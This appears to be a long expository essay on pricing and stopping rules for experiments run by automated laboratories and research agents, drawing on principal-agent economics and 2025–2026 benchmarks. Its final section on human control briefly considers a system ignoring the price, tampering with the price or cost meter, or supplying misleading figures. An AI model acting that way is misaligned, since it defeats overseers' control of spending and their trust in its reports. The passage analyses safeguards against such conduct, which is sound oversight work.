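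A supplier's knowledge matters most when capacity is scarce. Tian (2026), in *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems*, models a firm that delegates experiments to a manager, where each test uses up capacity that later tests may need. Under the model's conditions, the best plan is to run no tests at first and then test at the maximum rate as the final decision approaches. An early test therefore has an opportunity cost that the invoice doesn't show, and the supplier, who keeps the booking calendar, is best placed to estimate it. Because the supplier may also profit from the estimate, the payer should compare it with what other suppliers charge.

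A learned cost model does not profit from a higher price, but it can still set the price too low. Suppose ten assays are equally informative and each costs \$100, while the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of \$20. If the system picks the assay with the lowest predicted cost, that prediction will average about \$69. It will be about 31% too low on average, even though the model's predictions across all ten assays are right on average. The operator should therefore check the model against the actual costs of the experiments the system chose. The model also leaves out the cost of anything missing from its logs, such as a spill if none has happened yet.

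### A refund for products that pass

Researchers usually study these conflicts by writing down what each side wants and working out how the agent would respond to a given contract. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) does this for a developer that tests a new product in a series of trials. The regulator approves the product once the evidence is strong enough, and then refunds a fixed share of what the developer spent on trials. The developer gets nothing if it quits or the trials run out.

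Neither side knows how well the product works. The developer starts with a probability distribution over its success rate and updates it after each trial. Before each one, it chooses how many patients to enrol, or quits. Write $R$ for what approval is worth to the developer, $r$ for the refund share, $C$ for past spending and $c(n)$ for the cost of a trial with $n$ patients. If the next trial has a probability $q$ of bringing approval, the developer's value before trial $k$ is

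$$V_k = \max\Big\{0,\; \max_n \Big[-c(n) + q\,\big(R + r\,(C + c(n))\big) + (1-q)\, E[V_{k+1}]\Big]\Big\}$$

where the last term is the average value of going on if approval doesn't come. This is the same backwards calculation as before, with a prize for approval in place of information. For any number of successes so far, there is a number of failures beyond which the developer quits, and this limit never falls as successes accumulate.

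Because approval refunds part of past spending, a developer that has already spent a lot has more reason to run another trial. Normally, past spending should not affect that decision. In the antibiotic simulation below, a full-size trial costs \$62.1 million and approval is worth \$240 million. Without a refund, the last permitted trial is worth running if its chance of success is above 25.9%. With a refund of 10.8%, the required chance is 25.2% if it is the developer's first trial and 23.3% if it is the fourth.

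### Finding the best refund

A simpler example shows how the regulator can choose $r$. Suppose a trial costs \$60 million, approval is worth \$240 million to the developer, and a first trial succeeds half the time. After a failure, a second trial would succeed 20% of the time and bring in \$48 million on average. That is less than the trial costs, so the developer quits after one failure.

If a fraction $r$ of the developer's spending is refunded on approval, the plan with one trial is worth $60 + 30r$ to the developer, in millions of dollars, and the plan with up to two trials is worth $54 + 42r$. The number multiplying $r$ is the developer's average spending, counting spending on failed campaigns as zero. The two plans are worth the same at $r = 0.5$, so the developer gains from planning for a second trial only if the refund is more than 50%.

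If approval is worth \$2,000 million to society, the regulator's value is \$1,000 million without a refund and \$1,179 million with one. A higher refund would cost more without changing what the developer does. The refund costs \$21 million on average, but \$15 million of that goes to developers whose first trial succeeded and who needed no encouragement. Paying \$12 million towards each second trial would have had the same effect at an average cost of \$6 million.

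Artola Velasco and colleagues prove the general version. Each plan gives the developer a straight line in $r$, and the developer follows whichever line is highest. As $r$ rises, the developer can only move to steeper lines, so average spending on products that win approval never falls. Between two crossings the plan stays the same and the regulator merely pays more, so the best refund is either zero or one of the crossings. (The abstract calls the regulator's value convex in the refund. The proofs establish convexity for the developer's value, and the regulator's can jump at a crossing, as it does in the example.)

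To find the crossings, their algorithm solves the developer's problem at the lowest and highest permitted refunds and calculates where the two lines meet. It then solves the problem again at that refund. If no other plan does better there, it has found a crossing. Otherwise it has found a new plan, so it splits the range in two and repeats on each part. The regulator needs only an estimate of the developer's initial beliefs.

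### The antibiotic simulation

The simulated antibiotic cures 65% of patients, and the regulator wants evidence that it cures more than 50%. The developer may run up to four trials with up to 200 patients each. A trial costs \$48.9 million plus \$66,000 per patient, and sales after approval are worth \$240 million. These cost and sales figures come from published estimates.

The regulator measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if the product is no better than the benchmark, so a high score counts as evidence that it is better. The regulator multiplies the scores from successive trials and approves the product when the result reaches 20. The chance of approving a product that falls short of the benchmark is then at most 5%, no matter when the developer stops running trials.

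In this simulation, each cured patient multiplies the score by 1.46 and each failure divides it by 1.86. A first trial of 200 patients wins approval if at least 128 are cured. The true chance of this is about 64%, but the developer initially treats all cure rates as equally likely and so estimates it at 36%. The logarithm of the score rises on average only if the cure rate is above 62%. An antibiotic that cures 55% of patients would beat the benchmark, but its score would usually shrink as testing continued, and a refund would help little.

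When approval is worth \$2 billion to society, the best refund is 10.8% of trial costs. Compared with no refund, it lowers the chance that the developer quits by about 22% and raises the regulator's value by about 5.5%.

The larger gain comes from splitting the testing into stages. Artola Velasco and colleagues find that their scheme gives the regulator 50 to 60% more value than a single trial of up to 800 patients with no refund, and over 35% more than the same kind of trial with the best refund for it. The headline figure comes from the second comparison. A developer that can quit after a cheap first stage is more willing to start, just as the forward-looking system would pay more for tests it could order one at a time.

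"Social utility" in these results means the benefit of approval minus the refund. It leaves out the developer's share of the trial costs and any harm to trial patients. A regulator that maximises it could therefore encourage more testing than is worthwhile once these are counted. All the main results concern a drug that deserves approval, so they provide little evidence about refunds for developers with worse products.

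### One entry fee and no charge per round

In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) study a contract in which the agent pays once to enter and nothing for later rounds. They treat the fee as the cost of setting up a research programme. The agent earns a reward that depends on the evidence. Either side may end the contract, but the principal must announce its stopping rule in advance.

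The principal wants to deter agents whose products don't work. Chugg and colleagues prove that if rewards come only at the end, such agents cannot expect a profit under any stopping rule exactly when the reward divided by the entry fee is an e-process. An e-process is a running score whose average for an ineffective product is at most 1, however the agent decides when to stop. A principal who sets rewards this way can let agents choose when to stop, because waiting for a lucky result won't make an ineffective product profitable on average.

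The way the principal pays determines when a good agent will stop. If the principal pays rewards along the way and can't take them back, the agent should never leave, because it pays nothing to stay and might receive another reward. In one of the simulated contracts, the agent receives 1.6 times the entry fee when the evidence first reaches 2, another 0.4 times at 4 and another 0.8 times at 8. After the last payment, the agent neither gains nor loses by staying, so its tie-breaking rule determines whether the experiments continue.

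If the reward comes only at the end, the agent has to stop to collect it. Chugg and colleagues assume that the agent values the logarithm of the reward and discounts it by a factor $\delta$ per round. For a fixed way of scoring the evidence, the best rule is then to stop when the reward reaches a threshold. For a patient agent with an entry fee of 1, a good approximation to the threshold is

$$\ln(\text{reward}) = \frac{\text{average growth of } \ln(\text{reward}) \text{ per round}}{\ln(1/\delta)}$$

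The reward takes about $1/\ln(1/\delta)$ rounds to grow this large, or about 200 rounds at $\delta = 0.995$, no matter how informative the experiments are. With the test that is right 70% of the time, the evidence grows by an average of 0.082 nats per round, so the agent would wait for a reward about 13 million times its entry fee. No real principal would offer that much, but the calculation shows that only the agent's impatience ends the campaign when rounds are free and the reward has no ceiling.

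This is why the principal's own stopping rule is useful. A principal that needs a score of only 20 can announce that the contract ends at that score. With the 70% test, reaching it takes a little under 40 rounds on average. Chugg and colleagues also mention a finite budget and a fixed review date as reasons to set such a rule.

Charging for each round would give the agent a reason to stop, but it weakens the guarantee against ineffective products. A gambler with unlimited credit who doubles the stake after every loss is certain to come out ahead eventually, even in a fair game. An agent that pays by the round could in principle do something similar. Chugg and colleagues note that limiting total investment removes the problem. They also note that an earlier contract by Bates and colleagues, which charges by the round, fixes the number of rounds in advance. So a payer that charges by the round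 to shorten campaigns still needs a cap to keep this guarantee.

### A searcher who pays nothing

The loss is easiest to see when the agent searches and the principal pays for each inspection. Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022), in *Delegated Pandora's Box*, let an agent with its own preferences open the boxes in Weitzman's problem. The principal announces which results it would accept, then the agent opens whichever boxes it likes and proposes one result.

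Suppose a catalogue lists 10,000 compounds. Testing one costs \$80, and each has a 1% chance of being worth \$10,000 to the payer. A payer who searched alone would stop at the first success, after 100 tests on average, for an expected net gain of \$2,000. Suppose the payer instead delegates the search to a chemist who pays nothing and prefers some successful compounds to others, perhaps because they would make a better publication. The chemist has no reason to stop at the first success, since the next one might be more interesting. If every successful compound is acceptable, the chemist tests the whole catalogue for \$800,000.

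The payer can shorten the list of compounds it would accept, but then the chemist might find nothing. The best list has 23 compounds and gives the payer an expected net gain of \$224, about a ninth of what the payer could have earned alone. Bechtel and colleagues prove that cleverer rules about which results to accept don't solve the problem in general. In their worst cases with $n$ options, the fraction of the value the payer keeps shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^{1/4}$.

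The principal can do even worse when both sides pay the same amount for each test. In one of the paper's examples, with $n = 100$, a test costs each side 0.1 and has a 1% chance of being worth 100 to the principal and, independently, a 1% chance of being worth 100 to the searcher. If the principal accepts only results that are good for it, the searcher expects to gain just 0.01 from a test that costs 0.1, so it never starts. To get any testing done, the principal has to accept some results that are worthless to it. In the worst cases, the principal keeps a fraction that shrinks like $1/n$.

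Both failures become less severe if the principal can divide the cost of each test separately. In the example, the principal could ask the searcher to pay 0.01 and cover the rest itself. The searcher would then expect neither a gain nor a loss from each test, and would have no reason to depart from the principal's plan. Bechtel and colleagues prove that when the principal needs a single result, dividing costs this way preserves at least an eighth of the value the principal would get by searching alone. This guarantee holds only if the principal knows what results are worth to the searcher.

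It also helps the principal if the searcher can run tests for less than the principal could. If the searcher pays nothing and its tests cost the principal half as much as running its own, the principal can keep at least half the value it would get by searching alone. An automated laboratory might well offer a saving of that size.

A fixed number of tests gives a different kind of protection. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, prove that if the searcher examines a known number of options, the principal can keep at least half the value of choosing the best of them itself. It only has to announce a minimum value that it will accept. The argument is short when values vary continuously:

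- Set the minimum $T$ so that there is a 50% chance that at least one option exceeds it. The best option is worth at most $T$ plus the sum of every option's excess over $T$.
- Half the time, some option passes and the principal gets at least $T$.
- When an option passes, there is at least a 50% chance that no other does. The searcher must then propose it, so the principal also gets at least half of the average total excess.

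This protects the quality of the answer but doesn't shorten the search. The comparison is with a principal that also examines every option, while the payer in the catalogue example would have stopped at the first success. A cap of 23 tests gives that payer the same \$224 as the list of 23 compounds.

### When the payer can't tell whether an experiment took place

A campaign can also stop early because the payer doesn't trust the operator. In *The Financing of Innovation* (2005), the economists Dirk Bergemann and Ulrich Hege model an investor who funds an entrepreneur's project round by round. Neither knows whether the project can succeed, and the entrepreneur may divert the money instead of spending it on research. In their model, funding stops too early whether or not the investor can observe how the entrepreneur uses the money.

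A small example shows the mechanism when the investor can't observe it. Suppose the project is equally likely to be sound or hopeless. Each round costs \$1,000 and, if the project is sound, has a 30% chance of a success worth \$20,000. Every failure makes the project look worse, so the expected return from another round falls:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | \$3,000 | \$2,471 | \$1,973 | \$1,532 | \$1,162 | \$863 |

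The project should continue until it succeeds or has failed five times. But an operator can keep the \$1,000 and report a failure, and the payer will never know. To make honest work at least as attractive as keeping the money, the payer must promise the operator a share of any success, worth \$1,000 on average. Each round then costs the payer at least \$2,000, so the third round is not worth funding.

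The payer has to promise even more in the first round, because an operator who pockets that payment can still do the research in the second. Two rounds are still slightly better for the payer than one, with an expected net gain of \$1,036 instead of \$1,000. The campaign therefore ends after two failures, and the chance of success is 25.5% instead of 41.6%. The payer stops early because it has to pay the operator enough to keep it honest as well as pay for the research, not because anyone has misjudged the science or the cost of an experiment. Instrument records that prove each experiment took place would make the last three rounds worth funding.

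### Software with no money of its own

In the models with refunds, entry fees or diverted funds, the agent keeps some of the money and suffers when it loses any. An automated system does neither, so not all of the theory applies to it. The price it faces is a term in its objective, which a programmer can set to any value without compensating the system for a high one.

If a system pursues its objective as written and cannot change the price, the payer does not need to share rewards with it. The payer can subtract the actual cost of each experiment and leave the system no profit. In the example above, the system would run all five rounds, because it has no use for a diverted \$1,000. Refunds are unnecessary for the same reason. A payer that wants a longer campaign can lower the price directly, without making past spending matter.

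An entry fee does even less to limit the length of a campaign. It subtracts a constant from the objective, which may keep the system from starting, but once the campaign is under way, the fee is the same whether the system stops or continues. Software also doesn't discount later results unless someone programs it to. A system charged only an entry fee therefore needs an external stopping rule.

The result about free search applies almost unchanged to automated systems, since it doesn't depend on the searcher wanting money. A system that ranks compounds by a score and isn't charged for tests will go through the catalogue just as the chemist did. The problem is easier to fix, though, because the payer can add the missing \$80 to the system's objective without knowing or compensating anyone's private interests.

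The guaranteed 5% limit on wrongly approving a product that falls short of the benchmark also holds, because it follows from how the regulator scores the data and applies under any stopping rule. A payer can let a system decide when to stop and still rely on the final score, provided the data are genuine and the assumptions behind the score hold.

A company that sells automated research by the hour earns more if its software has a low default price per experiment, even though the software itself earns nothing. The contracts above apply to that company, and the natural precaution is for the payer to enter the price instead of relying on the default.

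### Dividing the job

Since no single party knows the whole cost, several parties should each supply the part they know. For the \$100 assay, the supplier and the equipment manager can quote for materials and machine time, the operator can add the cost of staff review, and the funder can estimate the cost of delay. The safety officer or regulator, who has seen more accidents than any one laboratory, can estimate the hazard and set a hard cap if the harm could rise steeply.

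The funder should choose λ, the exchange rate between dollars and nats, because it bears most of the cost and knows what else the money could buy. If the funder won't use the results, it should first ask the people who will use them what an answer is worth. The operator can then enter the price, but shouldn't be able to lower it on its own when a campaign is about to stop.

A mistake in a single cost item usually loses little money. If the true hazard cost is \$50 instead of \$5, the assay really costs \$145, and running ten assays instead of seven loses about \$80. A tenfold mistake in λ makes the campaign ten times too long and loses \$6,700, so λ most needs checking by a second person.

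## How automated laboratories and research agents are budgeted in 2026

In four documented cases from 2025 and 2026, people fixed the number of rounds, or the money and time available, and the system worked within those limits. Nobody seems to have set an exchange rate λ.

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests AI agents on six laboratory campaigns, each with three or four rounds of experiments. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduces a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, with a limit of \$300 and 72 hours per problem. *TINYSCIENTIST* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents research-agent software that works within a budget its user sets. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports the only physical campaign of the four, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology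 company Ginkgo Bioworks.

| Campaign | What ends it | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and Liu's laboratory benchmark | Completing three or four full rounds | Fixed rounds |
| Smith and colleagues' protein campaign | Six rounds, with no stated stopping rule | Rounds chosen by people |
| Yu and colleagues' software | The user's limits on repetitions and money | Limits |
| Epoch AI's mathematical benchmark | A verified proof, \$300 or 72 hours | Threshold and limits |
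| Tests by Cheng and Huan and by Xie and colleagues | The next experiment isn't worth its price | Price, with a cap |

Only the last row describes true price-based stopping, and those tests ran on simulations or recorded results. Four cases are too few to show how common each method is across laboratories, and two of them are benchmarks, which need equal budgets to compare agents fairly. But the four cases are consistent with Cheng and Huan's observation that researchers mostly fix the number of experiments or rely on an outside limit.

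### Fixed rounds

In Wen and Liu's benchmark, an agent starts with measurements of some designs, such as enzyme variants or catalysts, and orders a batch of new measurements in each round. The starting set can be large, with 2,088 variants in the nuclease campaign. After the last round, the agent delivers a model that predicts which untested designs will do well. To pass, the agent must have found enough good designs, and its model must rank a separate set of designs accurately. Five campaigns use recorded measurements from published experiments, and the propylene campaign uses a simulation from the original study.

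| Campaign | Rounds × batch | Total measurements | Share of available designs | Trials passed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease enzymes | 4 × 96 | 384 | 1.9% | 8 |
| Lead biosensors | 3 × 10 | 30 | 4.4% | 7 |
| Propylene catalysts | 3 × 20 | 60 | 8.2% | 6 |
| Suzuki reaction conditions | 4 × 48 | 192 | 6.9% | 12 |
| Oxygen-evolution catalysts | 4 × 48 | 192 | 5.6% | 13 |
| Magnetic alloys | 4 × 16 | 64 | 10.6% | 5 |

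A separate laboratory service holds the results and records every order in a ledger that the agent cannot modify. The service rejects repeat orders and batches of the wrong size, so the agent cannot exceed its budget or understate what it has used.

The agent must also use its whole budget. Every round requires a full batch, and the final check includes whether the agent completed every round, which it did in all 180 trials. This is closer to Weitzman's order to produce an exact amount than to a cap. Because an agent gains nothing by stopping when the next batch isn't worth running, the benchmark tests its choice of experiments but not its ability to decide when to stop.

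The records still show where a different length might have changed the result. In the biosensor campaign, an agent needs 21 good designs from 30 orders. In the trials that passed, about 70% of the first batch were good, while agents in the failed trials reached that rate only in the last round. Five of the failed trials ended with 19 good designs and a model accurate enough to pass. If each new design had a 50% chance of being good, a fourth batch of ten would have supplied the missing two with a probability of 99%. (With a longer campaign, Wen and Liu would presumably have set a higher pass mark, because they calibrate it to what a reference strategy achieves within the budget.)

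Stopping the weaker trials early would also have been risky. In five of the six campaigns, agents in the successful trials were finding good designs at three to ten times the random rate by the second round. But in the search for magnetic alloys, agents in the five successful trials found most of their good designs in the last two rounds. A funder who stopped funding poor performers halfway through might have ended all five trials.

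A high score isn't always a reason to stop, either. In one oxygen-evolution trial, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 1.85 times the requirement for finding good designs. But its predictive model passed the other test by only 4% and might have failed with fewer measurements.

Of the 180 trials, 51 passed. The costs Wen and Liu report are for running the AI models and range from \$6.91 for 18 trials with OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna to \$190.22 for 18 trials with Astra. Luna passed five trials and Astra passed 13, so each additional pass cost about \$23.

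All 180 trials together cost \$558 in model fees. They also used 27,660 measurements, which were free because nobody had to run a new experiment. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists \$39 per sample for testing whether a protein can be produced. At that price, the measurements would have cost almost \$1.1 million. The benchmark's assays are different, but even at a hundredth of that price, the measurements would have cost far more than the models. In a physical laboratory, a cheaper model could easily cost more overall if it needs one extra batch of measurements.

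Smith and colleagues also ran their campaign in rounds, but the rounds varied in size. They used GPT-5 to try to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The six rounds used 146, 32, 64, 48, 62 and 128 plates, and each plate could hold four copies of 78 different mixtures. Between rounds, staff added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access.

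The best cost per gram fell in every round, including the last, and Smith and colleagues do not explain why they stopped there. The campaign produced almost 150,000 data points in six months, which they consider enough to support reinforcement learning. A price based only on the value of cheaper protein would leave out this second use of the data.

### Limits on money and time

Yu and colleagues' software divides a research project into stages, such as proposing an idea, running code and writing a paper. In each stage, a language model revises its work up to a set number of times. A component called the checker gives each stage a share of the user's budget, estimates the cost and adjusts the number of revisions to fit. If spending still exceeds the budget, the checker ends the run.

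If the coding stage has \$2 and each revision costs \$0.25, the agent can make eight revisions. Halving the budget limits it to four, even if the fifth would have fixed a serious error, while doubling it allows sixteen, even if nothing is left to improve after eight. The budget limits spending but doesn't indicate whether another revision is worthwhile. A check that reacts only after spending exceeds the budget can also stop the agent one step too late, so a user with a strict limit should enter a slightly lower figure.

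Even this much budget control may be unusual among research agents. In 2025, Yu and colleagues compared their software with four other systems (AI Scientist, AI co-scientist, AI Researcher and Agent Laboratory) and found budget control in none of them, though they had an interest in the result. They also tested the checker with different budgets and models, but reported no figures on how close spending came to the budget.

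Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, sets spending and time limits in advance for every model it tests on its benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures. The conjectures come from problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and all were open in August 2026. An agent must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the official run, it gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of \$300 and 72 hours. The work requires no laboratory, so the \$300 covers the cost of running the model.

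Five models made 340 attempts. Only two attempts, both by a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, produced a solution within the limits. They cost \$218 and \$247.

A spending limit is accurate only if the prices used to calculate spending are accurate. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated Astra's spending using the prices of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that reached the \$300 limit had actually cost \$545 to \$572.

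Epoch AI recalculated the cost of every attempt and excluded a third solution that had cost \$405. It could not correct for the error's effect on the agent, which had a tool showing its remaining budget. When the agent had actually spent \$300, the tool showed about \$160 spent and \$140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the agent might have behaved differently with the right figure.

In this real case of mispricing, unlike the earlier examples, a spending limit ended the attempts. Under such a limit, pricing work at half its actual cost doubles the length of every unsuccessful attempt, however little the extra work is worth. At the correct prices, the 65 attempts that hit the limit cost between \$35,000 and \$37,000. Epoch AI's figure of roughly \$20,000 for the whole run matches 68 attempts at \$300 each, so it appears to count only the intended spending.

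### Stopping at a result

Epoch AI also uses a fixed threshold, ending an attempt as soon as the agent produces a verified solution. This works well because once a computer has checked a proof, more work on the same problem adds nothing to the score, whatever it costs. Deciding when to give up on an unsolved problem is harder.

Epoch AI's additional attempts give some idea of the cost of continuing after the official run. In these attempts, Epoch AI gave Astra larger budgets and varied the agent's configuration, without following the benchmark's fixed protocol. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems for a total of over \$220,000. The official run cost about \$10,000 per solution at the intended limit, while the next three solutions cost about \$67,000 each, or roughly another \$200,000 in total. On these averages, an organisation that valued each solution at \$30,000 should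 have paid for the official run but not the additional attempts. Epoch AI had another reason to continue, since repeated attempts also showed how much the outcome varied.

The \$300 limit was sometimes too low. Four of Astra's 14 solutions, counting repeat solutions of the same problem, cost more than \$300, and one of those cost \$1,384. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions come from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra had failed to solve 15 of the 17 within \$300 in the official run, so running out of money was weak evidence that a problem was too hard.

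To choose a better limit, Epoch AI would need to know how the chance of success grows with spending. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of this. The existing attempts aren't enough to work it out, because they used different budgets and configurations, and Epoch AI tried some problems more often than others.

A threshold would also have shortened the Ginkgo campaign. In the fourth round, GPT-5 found many mixtures that made protein at a lower cost per gram than the previous best in the same type of plate. Stopping there would have saved the 190 plates, out of 480, used in the last two rounds. But the cost per gram kept falling in both rounds, and protein yields jumped in the last one. Whether those gains justified the extra plates depends on the price of a plate and the value of cheaper protein, and Smith and colleagues report neither.

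### Close to a price, but not quite

Wen and Liu propose a scheduler for future trials in a physical laboratory, based on the estimated value of measurements. Before each round, it would estimate every agent's chance of passing a full campaign. Agents whose chance exceeded a set threshold would get full batches, as far as capacity allowed. The scheduler would then divide the remaining measurements in the way predicted to help most in identifying the best agent. An agent with poor prospects might get none, which would suspend its campaign for that round.

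The scheduler remains untested. It can assign a measurement to agent A instead of agent B, but nothing in it would favor leaving capacity unused to save money, because the number of rounds and the measurements available in each are fixed and using them carries no penalty.

With a modest change, the benchmark could test how well agents decide when to stop. Wen and Liu could let agents skip the remaining rounds and deduct points for every measurement in the ledger. For example, if a pass earned 100 points and each biosensor measurement deducted one, the last batch of ten would be worth ordering only if it raised the chance of passing by more than ten percentage points.

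### When experiments become cheaper

If automation lowers the actual cost of an experiment, the price should fall by the same proportion. That proportion can differ from the saving per gram of product. In Smith and colleagues' campaign, GPT-5 reduced the cost of ingredients by 40%, from \$698 to \$422 per gram of protein, but the cost per experiment fell by only 23%. The earlier recipe costs \$1,676 per litre, so a 20-microlitre reaction uses about 3.4 cents' worth of ingredients. The new recipe costs about \$1,283 per litre, or 2.6 cents per reaction. The rest of the saving per gram came from producing more protein in each reaction.

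When length is inversely proportional to price, as in the linear-Gaussian benchmark, a 23% price cut makes a campaign 31% longer and leaves total spending on ingredients unchanged. Entering the 40% cut by mistake would make the campaign 27% longer than it should be, but would lose only about 0.015 nats.

Ingredients are only part of the cost of an experiment. At 3.4 cents each, the ingredients for 150,000 reactions would cost about \$5,000, which can't cover six months in a robotic laboratory. Smith and colleagues write that reagents and consumables dominate the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories, but they don't give a full cost per experiment. Staff still prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), people also had to oversee reagent handling and improvements to the protocol.

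Machine time was also scarce. When the laboratory was busy, reactions that were meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30. A price based only on ingredients would not reflect this congestion, and the longer campaign would add to it.

Ginkgo expects customers to spend their savings on more experiments. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* summarises an interview in which Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, describes a shift from spending 95% on overhead to spending 90% on reagents, and ten times as much data per dollar. SynBioBeta, a biotechnology outlet, quotes a Ginkgo founder who also expects cheaper reagents to lead to more data. Ginkgo sells laboratory services, so it benefits if customers run more experiments. Kelly's figures are rough. If reagents made up the original 5% and their cost per experiment stayed the same, the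 shift would cut the total cost per experiment by a factor of 18, not ten.

Whether customers should spend the savings this way depends on what they want to learn. Suppose the actual cost of an assay and its price both fall from \$100 to \$10:

| What the campaign does | Average length at \$100 | Average length at \$10 | Spending at \$100 | Spending at \$10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures a quantity, at \$2,000 per nat | 10 | 100 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
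| Measures a quantity, with error costing \$10,000/n | 10 | 31.6 | \$1,000 | \$316 |
| Chooses between two theories with the 70% test, with a wrong answer costing \$10,000 | 9.3 | 17.4 | \$930 | \$174 |
| Searches a long catalogue in which one material in ten works and the first is worth \$800 | 0 | 10 | \$0 | \$100 |

Kelly's tenfold increase in data matches the first row, where the laboratory spends the whole saving on more assays. In the next two rows, it runs more experiments but saves most of the money. Only the last campaign costs more than before, because it wasn't worth starting at \$100 per test.

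The price still equals the actual cost in the longer campaigns in this table, so they are not runaway campaigns. The first laboratory pays \$1,000 for a hundred assays at \$10 each and gets information worth \$9,000. When each assay cost \$100, the same hundred cost \$10,000, which was more than the information was worth.

When the supplier's invoice falls tenfold, the actual cost may fall much less. The \$100 assay includes \$75 for materials and machine time and \$25 for staff review, delay and hazard. If automation cuts only the \$75 by 90%, the actual cost falls to \$32.50, and the first laboratory should run 31 assays. If someone lowers the price to \$10 because the invoice fell tenfold, the laboratory runs 100 assays and loses about \$1,070. At a quarter of an hour per assay, its staff also spend 25 hours on reviews instead of about eight.

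## Whether a human-set price keeps campaign length under human control

A person can choose the price of an experiment and still not control how long the campaign lasts. The system may ignore the price, find experiments that the price doesn't cover, or supply figures that make it meaningless. An arrangement keeps the length under human control if it passes four tests:

- People can forecast the length from the price before the campaign starts.
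- When they change the price, the length changes about as much as they expect.
- The system can't affect the price or the meter that records what experiments cost.
- If any of this fails, someone notices while there is still time to act.

| Arrangement | Can people forecast the length? | Does the length follow the price? | Are the price and meter out of the system's reach? | Does someone notice failures? |
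|---|---|---|---|---|
| People run each proposed experiment | Only if they commit to a price | Only if they apply it | Yes, apart from persuasion | Usually, one experiment at a time |
| The system stops by a human-set price | Yes, if its model is sound | Yes in code, unreliably in a prompt | Only if someone builds it that way | Only if someone checks the forecast |
| The system estimates its own costs | Only as well as it estimates them | Partly | No | Only if someone checks the invoices |
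| A hard cap sits above any of these | They know the longest it can be | Only below the cap | Yes, if the cap is enforced from outside | Reaching the cap is a clear sign |

### When people run every experiment

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The system forms competing theories from the data, gives each a probability, and samples experiments likely to tell them apart. People then perform or simulate these experiments, add the results to the data, and start the cycle again.

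The generator, a neural network, samples experiments with a higher expected information gain more often. A second network estimates that gain. It is trained on simulated cases, each made up of an experiment, a theory and an outcome sampled as if that theory were true. Its target is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under that theory to its average probability over all theories. For the 70% test at even odds, a result that favours the true theory gives ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.336 nats, and a misleading result gives ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.511. The expected gain of the test is the average of these values weighted 70 to 30, which is 0.082 nats.

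Bengio and colleagues discuss how much computing these networks need for training, but their account of the cycle includes no price for running an experiment and no stopping rule. The generator's output doesn't show when to stop either. If the generator samples in proportion to gain, as networks of this type usually do, a tenfold fall in every gain leaves the probability of each proposal unchanged. The second network does estimate the size of the gain, so a laboratory could stop when the largest estimate falls below a price, but this would be a one-step rule with the weaknesses of all such rules.

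Until somebody adds a price, the campaign lasts as long as people keep running experiments. They are in control in the sense that nothing happens without them, and the system can influence them only through its output. But there is no price from which to forecast the length, and one technician might stop after five experiments while another, given the same proposals, might stop after fifty.

People can also approve the set-up without approving each experiment. In the self-driving laboratory of *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent proposes the chemistry and a named technician certifies that the right materials are in place. This protects against errors such as a misplaced vial, but it doesn't limit how long the campaign runs.

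### One number for thousands of experiments

The main advantage of a price is that people can inspect one number instead of approving every experiment, and setting that number takes the same effort however many experiments the campaign runs. The protein campaign at Ginkgo produced almost 150,000 data points. At 15 minutes each, approving them would have taken about 37,500 hours, or 19 years of full-time work.

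A price may also give humans better control over campaign length than approving experiments one at a time. Someone who approves each experiment separately can easily find every one reasonable without ever asking whether the campaign has already produced enough information. A stopping rule with a price checks this after every result. An outside auditor can compare the price with the list of costs and simulate the campaign before it starts. If the price is wrong, one correction applies to every later decision.

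The price also gives a rough forecast before anyone has chosen the experiments. A system that stops by the price expects to gain at least as much information as it pays for, and with a fixed list of theories, it can't expect to gain more than its initial entropy. Therefore

$$\text{average length} \le \frac{\text{initial entropy}}{\text{price}}$$

At a price of 0.05 nats, a campaign to choose between two equally likely theories can run for at most 13.9 experiments on average. For a thousand equally likely theories, the limit is 138. The limit is loose, since a one-step rule with the 70% test stops after about 3.4 tests at this price. It also assumes that the system's predictions are right on average, and it doesn't apply to measuring a continuous quantity. Still, anyone can calculate it by hand, and a campaign that runs far longer than the limit deserves an explanation.

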